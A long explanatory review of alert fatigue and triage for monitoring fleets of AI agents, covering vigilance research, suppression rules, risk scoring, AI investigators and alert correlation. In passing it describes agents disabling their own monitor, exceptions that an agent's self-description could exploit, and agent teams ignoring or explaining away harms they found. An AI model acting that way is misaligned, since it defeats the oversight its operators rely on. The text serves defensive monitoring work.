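Statistics about ignored alerts mostly come from vendors. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) covers a survey for the security company Illumio, in which 67% of teams reported averaging more than 2,000 alerts a day. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) takes its headline from a Ponemon Institute study sponsored by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue*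 (2024), Chuvakin, who works at Google, lists such numbers, including a claim that teams ignore 62% of the 3,832 alerts they get each day. He calls a lot of this data "befuddling, conflicting and useless".

"Ignored" and "uninvestigated" have no fixed meaning, which is a more basic problem than sponsorship, since sponsorship alone doesn't make a number wrong. At the supercomputing centre, the automatic system handled 45% of alerts as intended. A survey might count those alerts as ignored because no person investigated them. Respondents may also be estimating from memory.

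Some figures are hard to trace. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the company TandemTrace sponsored, cites the 2025 SANS survey as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Crowley's published report on that survey contains neither figure. Both may come from unpublished responses, but readers cannot verify this.

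Counts from a company's own logs are somewhat better. SC Media reports that the security firm Arctic Wolf classed 71% of the alerts its customers received between May 2024 and April 2025 as false alarms, across more than 10,000 customer environments. This is consistent with the analyst who said 99%, because the share of false alarms depends on how much filtering is done before the count.

### Attention declines during a long watch

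The classic experiment on sustained attention was a response to radar operators missing submarines on long wartime patrols. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had observers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one small step per second. Twelve times per half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Most of the decline came early, long before the end of a normal shift. When observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared.

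Alert triage differs from Mackworth's task in ways that probably help reviewers. His observers waited passively for brief signals, whereas an analyst opens an alert, works at their own pace and has to record a decision. His result applies most directly to someone watching a live dashboard of agent activity, and least to a team like OpenAI's in March 2026, whose monitor produced about seven alerts a day, leaving reviewers time for other work in between.

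### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People probably learn to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

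Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that some of these misses were hasty key presses. When they let people correct their last answer in a similar task, most of the effect vanished. Wolfe and colleagues then repeated the work with more realistic luggage images and found that the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers, so hasty key presses explain at most part of it.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

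Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied the same question in computer security in *Hacking the Human*. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks succeeded significantly more often in the 1% group. Each participant in that group saw only three attacks, so the individual scores are crude, but the effect is in the same direction as in the image searches. Sawyer and Hancock called this a prevalence paradox, in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as software blocks more of them.

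Whether the paradox applies to a fleet depends on which alerts the software removes. Discarding false alerts makes genuine ones more common in the queue. In the illustrative fleet, the better second stage raised precision from 0.4% to 15%, which should make reviewers more attentive as well as less busy. But if automated investigators also resolve the obvious genuine cases, the genuine alerts left for people may again be rare in the queue, and subtler than before.

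Hiring more reviewers does not solve the problem of real threats being rare, since each new reviewer faces the same mix of alerts, but practice on real cases might help. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes work by Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained people on simulated intrusion alarms and then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. Those who trained on a set with 52% real alarms caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms than those who trained on one with 12%. Wolfe's group likewise found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses afterwards. These findings are one argument for planting test alerts in the queue.

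### Alarms that are usually wrong

A reviewer who has learned to distrust an alarm may notice it and still decide not to act. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task, having told them that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms would be genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to that probability, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when told that 25% were genuine. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

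Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look the same, because someone who answers a random quarter of them answers only a quarter of the genuine ones. In the illustrative fleet, where 0.4% of alerts are genuine, a reviewer who matched exactly would act on one alert in 250 and miss nearly all the genuine ones. Real reviewers can open the alert and check, which should help a lot. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises later studies in which people who knew a system was unreliable checked its alarms more often and took longer to respond. If the system gave them too little information to check the alarms, they drifted towards accepting them all or ignoring them all.

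An alert on an agent should include the evidence behind it, such as the command the agent ran and the rule it appeared to break. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts begin with the tools they consider reliable, so reviewers may leave alerts from an agent monitor with a bad record until last. Adding staff would allow more time to check those alerts but would not give reviewers more reason to believe them.

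Clinical software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and doctors override most of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, compared two explanations for this using the records of 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more to handle and when more of the alerts were uninformative. If they became desensitised, they should accept a newly introduced alert less and less as the months went by.

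The evidence favoured overload. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. A third of all reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time.

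This study was observational. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, so the doctor may have good reasons to attend to something else first. Overriding a reminder is also not always a mistake. Still, the result suggests that people tire more from having many alerts compete for one decision, and from seeing alerts they have already considered, than from the total amount of work. For a fleet, a priority would then be to stop a monitor from raising the same flag on the same agent again after a reviewer has explained it.

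### Alarm floods in control rooms

Reviewers can be overwhelmed even when every alarm is true. On 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty. About five hours after the first disturbance, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

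*The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997), the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. The plant's designers had given high priority to 87% of the alarms, so the priority labels barely helped the operators choose among them, and the important warnings got lost among the rest. The displays also gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that material was going in and not coming out.

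A flood of this kind usually starts with one fault, which upsets part of the plant. The upset spreads, and each affected instrument triggers an alarm. The 300 simultaneous alerts in the earlier queue example would also come from one spreading fault, and a reviewer who took them in order would be in the same position as the Milford Haven operators.

Process industries responded with limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best-known guidance, *Publication 191* from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, sets separate limits for normal running and emergencies.

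| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | One in 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
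| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Over 100 | Excessive; the operator will probably abandon the alarm system |

Under ISA-18.2, a related American standard, an alarm flood begins when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, two operators were getting about 250 every ten minutes.

These limits rest largely on industry experience, and the numbers don't transfer directly to agent monitoring. A control-room alarm usually calls for a quick, known action. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to investigate an alert, then one alert every ten minutes, which the guidance calls acceptable, is twice what the reviewer can handle. Monitoring teams can still use the practice of setting a maximum load per reviewer for normal days and a separate limit for the first minutes of an emergency.

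### An alert that reached people: Target, 2013

In late 2013, intruders installed malware on the payment systems of Target, an American retailer, and stole about 40 million card numbers. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye, which detected the malware and raised an alarm. Target's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

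People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, and it may be one. Target said afterwards that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up, which would mean that somebody looked at the alert and misjudged it. It is not publicly known how many similar alerts the Minneapolis team had that week, or how many of the tool's earlier warnings had come to nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the tool, and note that many SOCs disable automatic responses because they don't trust detectors enough to risk disrupting the business.

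If distrust was the cause, more analysts in Minneapolis would have made little difference. The weak point was the handover, where one team passed its concern to another that did not share it. The same problem could easily recur in a fleet where an AI system triages and a person decides, particularly if the person receives a severity label without the reasons for it.

### What tests on analysts show

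The evidence from security work is thin. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) reviewed the literature in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* and found 55 relevant papers with user studies. Most relied on interviews, and only seven had people carry out a practical exercise in the field. Analysts can describe in interviews what they find tiresome, but they cannot report attacks they failed to notice.

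*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* varied the share of false alarms. Volunteers at a university played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities sooner than anyone could travel between them. Half the alarms were false for 25 volunteers, and 86% were false for 26. None of the volunteers knew the rate or got feedback.

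| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of real threats escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalations that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The greater number of false alarms, rather than worse judgement, explains nearly all of the drop in precision from 80% to 33%. If the 86% group had made each kind of error as often as the other group, its precision would still have fallen to between 30% and 40%, because it had 43 false alarms to get wrong instead of 25. The share of correct decisions was practically the same in both groups.

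The 86% group took 40% longer, perhaps because it saw too few real threats to learn what one looked like. False alarms may also take longer to judge than real threats, but the paper did not test this. The difference in missed threats was not statistically significant, but each person in the 86% group saw only seven real threats, so the experiment could easily have failed to show a modest decline in detection. It also lasted less than an hour, so it tells us little about how reviewers perform after many shifts.

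One volunteer in the 86% group said they escalated many more alarms than seemed justified because they didn't want to miss a threat. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they also pass on doubtful alarms, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Heavy loads can thus lead reviewers to escalate too many alarms as well as dismiss too many, and the extra escalations then overload senior staff.

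Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 working analysts on six real cases from their own SOC. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases. Of their 72 classifications, 60 (83%) were correct, but dismissing every case would have scored 67% because four of the six were false alarms.

The analysts gave a correct explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed alerts triggered by a developer's normal work, but only one could say why the alerts were harmless. Some confirmed that the activity had just felt normal. Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they had failed to find it in the time available. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations.

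This study did not vary the alert load, so it cannot show that overload caused the weak explanations. It does show that experienced people get through a queue by recognising familiar patterns and moving on. This works for familiar alerts but fails when a new kind of incident resembles a known nuisance alert. It also leaves a poor record for anyone who later wants to know whether two closed alerts had the same cause.

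Only a few of the effects described here have direct support from security work. An experiment with simulated email supports the effect of rarity, and one with university volunteers supports the slowing of triage. Laboratory and clinical studies provide the evidence that attention fades over a long watch, that people match their responses to an alarm's reliability, and that repeated alerts lose their effect. None of these studies had people review the traces of AI agents, which are longer than a login alert and may include the agent's plausible account of what it was doing.

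### Choosing a remedy

A team whose reviewers miss things needs to know which problem it has, and the pattern of misses offers some clues.

| Problem | Likely pattern of misses | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More misses when the queue is long or alerts arrive in bursts | More reviewers, fewer repeats, grouping alerts from one incident |
| Learned distrust | Misses concentrated on detectors with a poor record, even on quiet days | Repairing or withdrawing those detectors, showing the evidence with each alert |
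| Rarity | Misses across all detectors, including on quiet days | Removing false alerts, practice on realistic cases with feedback |

Fixing one of these problems can leave another unchanged or make it worse. In the illustrative fleet, each of the 21 reviewers reads about 24 alerts a day and sees a genuine one roughly every 12 working days. Doubling the team would cut each reviewer's load to 12 alerts a day and allow twice as long for each, which would deal with the overload. But the share of genuine alerts would still be 0.4%, and each reviewer would see one only about every 23 working days. Removing most of the false alerts would help with all three problems, provided the filter doesn't discard the genuine ones.

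The patterns in the table are inferred from the experiments, and a team can check them only if it knows which alerts its reviewers got wrong. With ordinary records, a team learns that an alert was wrongly dismissed only when the damage is discovered later. In a well-run fleet that might happen a few times a year, which is too few cases to tell whether reviewers are tired or distrust the alerts.

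## Filtering, ranking and automated review of alerts

Monitoring teams commonly reduce the number of alerts people must read by suppressing the kinds they consider harmless, ranking alerts by how suspicious they seem, or having an AI system investigate them first. All of these methods leave some alerts unread by people, and a few of those may be genuine.

### Suppression rules

A clean-up agent that deletes thousands of temporary files every night may trigger the same alert each time. Adding an exception for that agent in that folder stops the alert with almost no effort. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish changes like this from filtering, in which software screens out alerts after the monitor has raised them. Filtered alerts can be stored for later investigation, which is impossible with an exception because the monitor never raises the alert.

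*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked exceptions to detection rules over time. Companies rarely publish their detection rules, so the study used SigmaHQ, a public collection that many commercial and open monitoring systems copy from. The data cover just over nine years, up to April 2026, and include 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's detection logic. An exception in these rules is a clause of the form "alert on this, but not if that", so a program can find new exceptions by comparing successive versions of a rule.

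Maintainers added exceptions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. About half of the removals came within six months, and almost none came after two years. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exception when its rule was the only one in the collection covering an attack technique.

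Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest an explanation, which they did not test. Analysts usually reconsider a rule because it has just raised an alert, and an exception prevents those alerts.

One of the rules raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that handles backup copies of files. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a disk. The rule had accumulated 27 exceptions, of which 24 were still in force, and maintainers had only changed the spelling of the other three. In October 2022 a maintainer added an exception for everything in the standard folders for installed programs, with a comment asking each company to list its own backup software instead. That exception was still there three and a half years later, and every company that copies the rule copies the exception too.

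A long-lived exception may still be correct, since a backup program that was legitimate in 2021 probably still is. The study's data could not show which exceptions were wrong. SigmaHQ's maintainers also respond to reports from many companies, so a team that tunes rules for its own systems may behave differently. Still, the imbalance between additions and removals is too large to be a counting error.

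To make a review manageable, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose starting with exceptions that are broad and depend on something any program could imitate, such as a file name. These made up 12% of the file-path entries in their data. Another 18% were narrow and named locations that only a privileged program can write to, so reviewers could skip those.

An agent's description of its own task, like a file name, is easy to imitate, so an alert exception for runs described as maintenance would cover any agent that describes its work that way, even mistakenly. Tying the exception to a permission that the agent cannot edit would limit it to approved work.

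Exceptions for agents probably also go out of date faster than those for office software, because a company may replace the model behind an agent every few months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend expiry or review dates. For a fleet, it would make sense for an exception to lapse whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. The team should also keep counting the alerts each exception suppresses. If the clean-up exception normally hides 40 alerts a night and one night hides 900, someone should investigate.

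### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting assigns points to each weak signal and adds them up for each user or machine. A reviewer receives a case only when the total passes a threshold. For example, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic are each unremarkable, but if all three occur on one machine within a day, malware may be stealing data. Security teams have used the method since about 2018, and some report large gains, including one team that says it cut its alerts by 80%.

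In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting. They ranked all alerts by score instead of using a score threshold, so that reviewers could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. They used eight sets of labelled alerts, one of which came from a real company's servers and contained 15,060 alerts from less than a week, including a simulated attack. The other seven came from test networks with simulated users.

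The table shows AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Basis for the score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity level set by the rule's author | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same machine within about a minute | 0.81 |
| Many different kinds of alert on the same machine within about an hour | 0.87 |
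| Kinds of alert that are rare that day | 0.48 |
| Alerts that do not follow a regular schedule | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |
| The same combination, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

Uetz and colleagues set the weights for the combinations on seven datasets and tested them on the eighth. In the dataset with the lowest base rate, 44 of 9,186 alerts were genuine. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, whereas ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. That tenth is still more than 900 alerts, about 95% of them false. Real queues are likely to be worse, since about 0.5% of the alerts in this dataset were genuine, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing centre.

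The last row of the table matters most for fleets. The system reaches 0.92 only if it uses events from both before and after an alert, which delays the alert's score by about half an hour. If it scores each alert immediately, it does barely better than severity. Uetz and colleagues consider the delay manageable, but it removes most of the benefit for a team that wants to stop an agent mid-run. A compromise is to score each alert on arrival and again half an hour later.

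The two best single methods also rank alerts higher when they arrive in groups. At the supercomputing centre, the cryptocurrency miner triggered only one relevant alert, which these methods would have ranked low. Scoring by rarity might have helped, but it did no better than chance across the eight datasets. An action that is dangerous on its own, such as an agent disabling its own monitor, should therefore trigger a page whatever its score.

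### What should hold the score in a fleet

Office monitoring usually attaches the score to a user or machine, and this choice affects the results. Uetz and colleagues found that grouping alerts by the sender's address improved the ranking for one set of network alerts, while grouping by the recipient's address worked better for another. They did not test agents, so the comparison below is based only on reasoning.

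| Score held by | What it would reveal | What it would miss | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent run | One agent taking many slightly suspicious steps | One weak alert in each of many runs | Stop the run |
| The task | Subagents or repeated attempts that each do a small part of something harmful | A fault that affects unrelated tasks | Suspend the task and its permissions |
| The model version | A new version that misbehaves slightly more often everywhere | A fault in one tool | Return to the previous version |
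| The shared service, such as a tool or database that many agents use | A fault that affects every agent using the service | One bad run among thousands of normal ones | Repair or disconnect the service |

Suppose each weak alert adds 5 points to a score, and a case opens for review when the score reaches 50. A faulty tool causes 300 agents to raise one weak alert each. If the system totals points by run, no case opens because no run has more than 5 points. Totaling them by tool would give the faulty tool 1,500 points, enough to open a case.

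Simple totals don't work for anything that many runs share, such as a model version or a service. The illustrative fleet produces about 500 false alerts a day. If all its agents run on one model version, that version accumulates 2,500 points a day from harmless work, enough to open a new case roughly every half hour. Scores for versions and services should instead compare the number of alerts per thousand runs with its usual level.

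A team can keep several of these scores at once because they take little compute. Uetz and colleagues processed 413 alerts a second on a single thread of a desktop computer. If a team can maintain only two, the scores for the run and the shared service seem the best pair, since they cover both a single misbehaving agent and a widespread fault.

### How an AI investigator works

The top-ranked alerts still need investigation, and software has done part of this work for years. In *After the Breach*, Rao (2024) surveys systems that trace a suspicious event back through the logs to its cause, and notes that they tend to assume the logs contain every relevant event. Unlike these systems, which follow fixed procedures, a language model can choose what to look up next.

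Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple investigator that works as follows:

1. A fixed query counts the events around the time of the alert and lists the most frequent alert types and network addresses.
2. A language model reads the alert and this overview, then chooses up to four prepared queries. It can write one more itself, and it must also search the text logs for keywords.
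3. Ordinary software runs the queries. It blocks any that could change data and limits how much each one returns.
4. The model, in a new call, condenses the evidence into a summary with a confidence score.
5. A final call reads that summary and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. It can also ask for more evidence, which sends the investigation through one more round.

The final call sees only the summary, so evidence that the summary leaves out cannot affect the verdict.

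Eilertsen and colleagues tested four models on two half-hour log extracts from a simulated web server, one taken during an attack and the other during a quiet period. They invented the alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model investigated each extract 100 times.

| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period judged benign | Quiet period judged uncertain |
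|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

When the models received only the alert and the overview, none ever judged the attack malicious, so gathering evidence helped. But these percentages measure how consistently a model judges one attack and one quiet period. They are weak evidence of how often it would be right across many different alerts. GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it called every quiet period uncertain, so a team using it would have saved no work. All four models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

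### How often AI triage dismisses real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI triage on a wider range of alerts. They replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. An AI system started from each alert and decided what to search for. They compared five methods, all using GPT-4.1, that ranged from one quick pass with a few searches to elaborate self-checking. The quick pass did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst method dismissed 70.2%.

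The traces show that the methods often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One method, which used each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. But an empty result may only mean that the search covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour. The methods also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

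Asking the model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that separates these jobs. One agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict. Another sees the evidence, but not the first agent's private reasoning, and challenges the proposal. A judge then decides or requests more evidence, and it requires a stronger case to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. About 95% of the alerts sent to people were genuine.

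The benchmark gives little evidence that AI investigation beats much simpler methods. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that raised no false alerts in the sample. A one-line filter, written in hindsight to escalate everything from those two rules, would have caught 98% of the attack alerts. Uetz and colleagues used alerts from the same simulated attack as one of their eight datasets, and severity alone scored 0.99 on it. The 40% miss rate also looks worse, because a simple ranking would probably have put many of the dismissed alerts near the top.

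*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. In its two-day experimental runs, a language model read each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it. The model reduced false alerts from about 33 a day to about 3, but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts whose evidence included an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught, 12 to 17 were left with no alert in the queue. These losses are much greater than in the illustrative fleet, where the second stage dismissed 5% of genuine alerts.

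Evidence from working security operations centres is scarcer. Stellar Cyber, which sells an automatic triage product, reports that in customers' use the product closed 64% of false positives and that analysts "almost always agree" with it. The company has an interest in these results, and agreement is a poor measure of accuracy because analysts who see the product's verdict first may adopt it.

### When people accept a wrong verdict

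Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how it can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In triage, an analyst might close a genuine alert because the AI called it benign, or never look at one that the AI had already closed.

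Most estimates of how often people accept wrong advice come from outside security work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of their answers, compared with 18.2% for the public.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online participants who had little reason to check the AI's advice. This is mildly reassuring about security analysts, although those with long queues also have a reason not to check. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert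 Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how an AI system's displayed confidence affects analysts' decisions to escalate.

*Trusting the Tool* also summarises what reduces over-reliance on AI. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, which is another reason to show reviewers the evidence behind each alert. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. Doing so for every alert would cancel out the time the AI saves, but a team could do it for a small sample.

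Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts finds few errors, however. In the illustrative fleet, the second stage closes nearly 500 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses about 33 genuine ones a year. Checking one closed alert in 20 would take about eight hours a day and find fewer than two of those 33 each year. Planting test alerts with known answers would measure the error rate much faster, provided they resemble real incidents.

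### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

An AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent it is checking, especially if both are built on the same model and have learned the same associations. For example, an agent might delete a shared folder because the folder's name makes it look like temporary storage, and the reviewer might approve the deletion for the same reason. Reading the agent's reasoning may make this more likely, since that reasoning has already led one copy of the model to the wrong conclusion.

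Shared errors sharply reduce the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss a share m of genuine alerts, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of alerts, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same alerts, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

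Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods with the same model, and all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If the errors had been independent and occurred at the same rates, all five methods would have missed about nine of the same alerts. Part of this overlap must come from alerts that are hard for any reviewer. For instance, two of the 26 matched harmless log lines exactly, apart from the time and process number.

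Together, the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%, while the best single method caught 60%. A team that escalated every alert flagged by any of the five would catch the same 88%, but it would also escalate 14% of the harmless alerts. Majority voting makes less work for reviewers but can lose the gain in detection. One of the five methods took a majority vote among three investigations by the same model, and it caught only 46%.

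Results may vary more between models than between methods. Eilertsen and colleagues gave models the same prompts and the same harmless logs, but Claude 3 Haiku usually judged the logs benign and GPT-5-mini never did. This suggests letting the system close an alert only when two unrelated models agree that it is harmless, and sending disagreements to a person. Doing so requires more computation and escalates more alerts. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors will not be fully independent.

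AIDA used a single model for all its roles, so hiding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer may provide much of the benefit without a second model. None of these experiments compared a reviewer that shares the agent's model with one that does not. A company could run that comparison by giving both reviewers recorded incidents that its agents caused and counting how many each dismisses.

### Diffusion of responsibility

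Adding reviewers can also backfire if each one leaves the problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Aligning AI Teams*, though in teams of agents doing ordinary work, not triage. They built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group.

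Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

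The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the two weaker models.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage. After the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

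The AI model that labelled these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, teams again did worse, but these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

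AI triage often divides the work in a similar way. In the investigator built by Eilertsen and colleagues, one call chooses the searches, another summarises the results and a third gives the verdict. Each could do its part well even if none of them checked whether the searches covered the right machine. AIDA's judge is responsible for that check, and it can refuse to close an alert and request more evidence. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the judge, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, fell from 0.952 to 0.895. The drop is modest and the benchmark is easy, but the result is consistent with the team experiments. If several AI components handle an alert, one of them should be responsible for the decision to close it.

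## How separate alerts are joined into one incident

Alert correlation groups alerts that appear to have something in common, whereas triage judges them one at a time. *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (Mirheidari, Arshad and Jalili, 2018) divides the older methods into those that compare the features of alerts, those that use expert knowledge of how attacks unfold, and those that learn statistical patterns from past alerts. Newer methods also trace cause and effect through system records.

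### Matching on shared features

Two alerts that name the same machine and the same kind of behaviour at nearly the same time probably belong together. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their system keeps a list of existing groups and handles each new alert as follows:

1. It finds the features that the alert and a group both have, such as the source address, the target, the class of attack and the time.
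2. It scores the similarity of each feature from 0 to 1. Two different addresses in the same part of a network still score fairly high.
3. It rejects the match if any feature scores below the minimum set for it.
4. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the scores.
5. It adds the alert to the most similar group, or starts a new group if no average passes the threshold.

The weighted average is

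similarity = Σ (E × S) / Σ E

where S is the similarity of one feature and E is how strongly one would expect that feature to match if the alerts were related. E depends on the situation. Attackers who flood a server with traffic often fake their source address, for example, so in that case the address gets a low weight.

Valdes and Skinner ran the procedure three times with different settings. The first run joined repeated reports from one detector, the second joined reports of the same event from different detectors, and the third joined different steps of one attack.

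Over three weeks of live traffic, the system combined 4,439 alerts into 604 groups, an 86% reduction, though the paper's summary gives a reduction of one-half to two-thirds for live traffic. One group contained ten small probes, sent from two similar addresses over almost six days, that together made up a slow search for open ports.

A simulated break-in produced more than 1,000 alerts in about 15 minutes, and the first run alone cut them to about sixty. Most of the original alerts were triggered by file uploads that the site allowed, so the reduction came mainly from grouping repeated harmless alerts. Later runs handled the harder task of connecting the steps of the break-in, including the attacker's use of one compromised machine to reach another.

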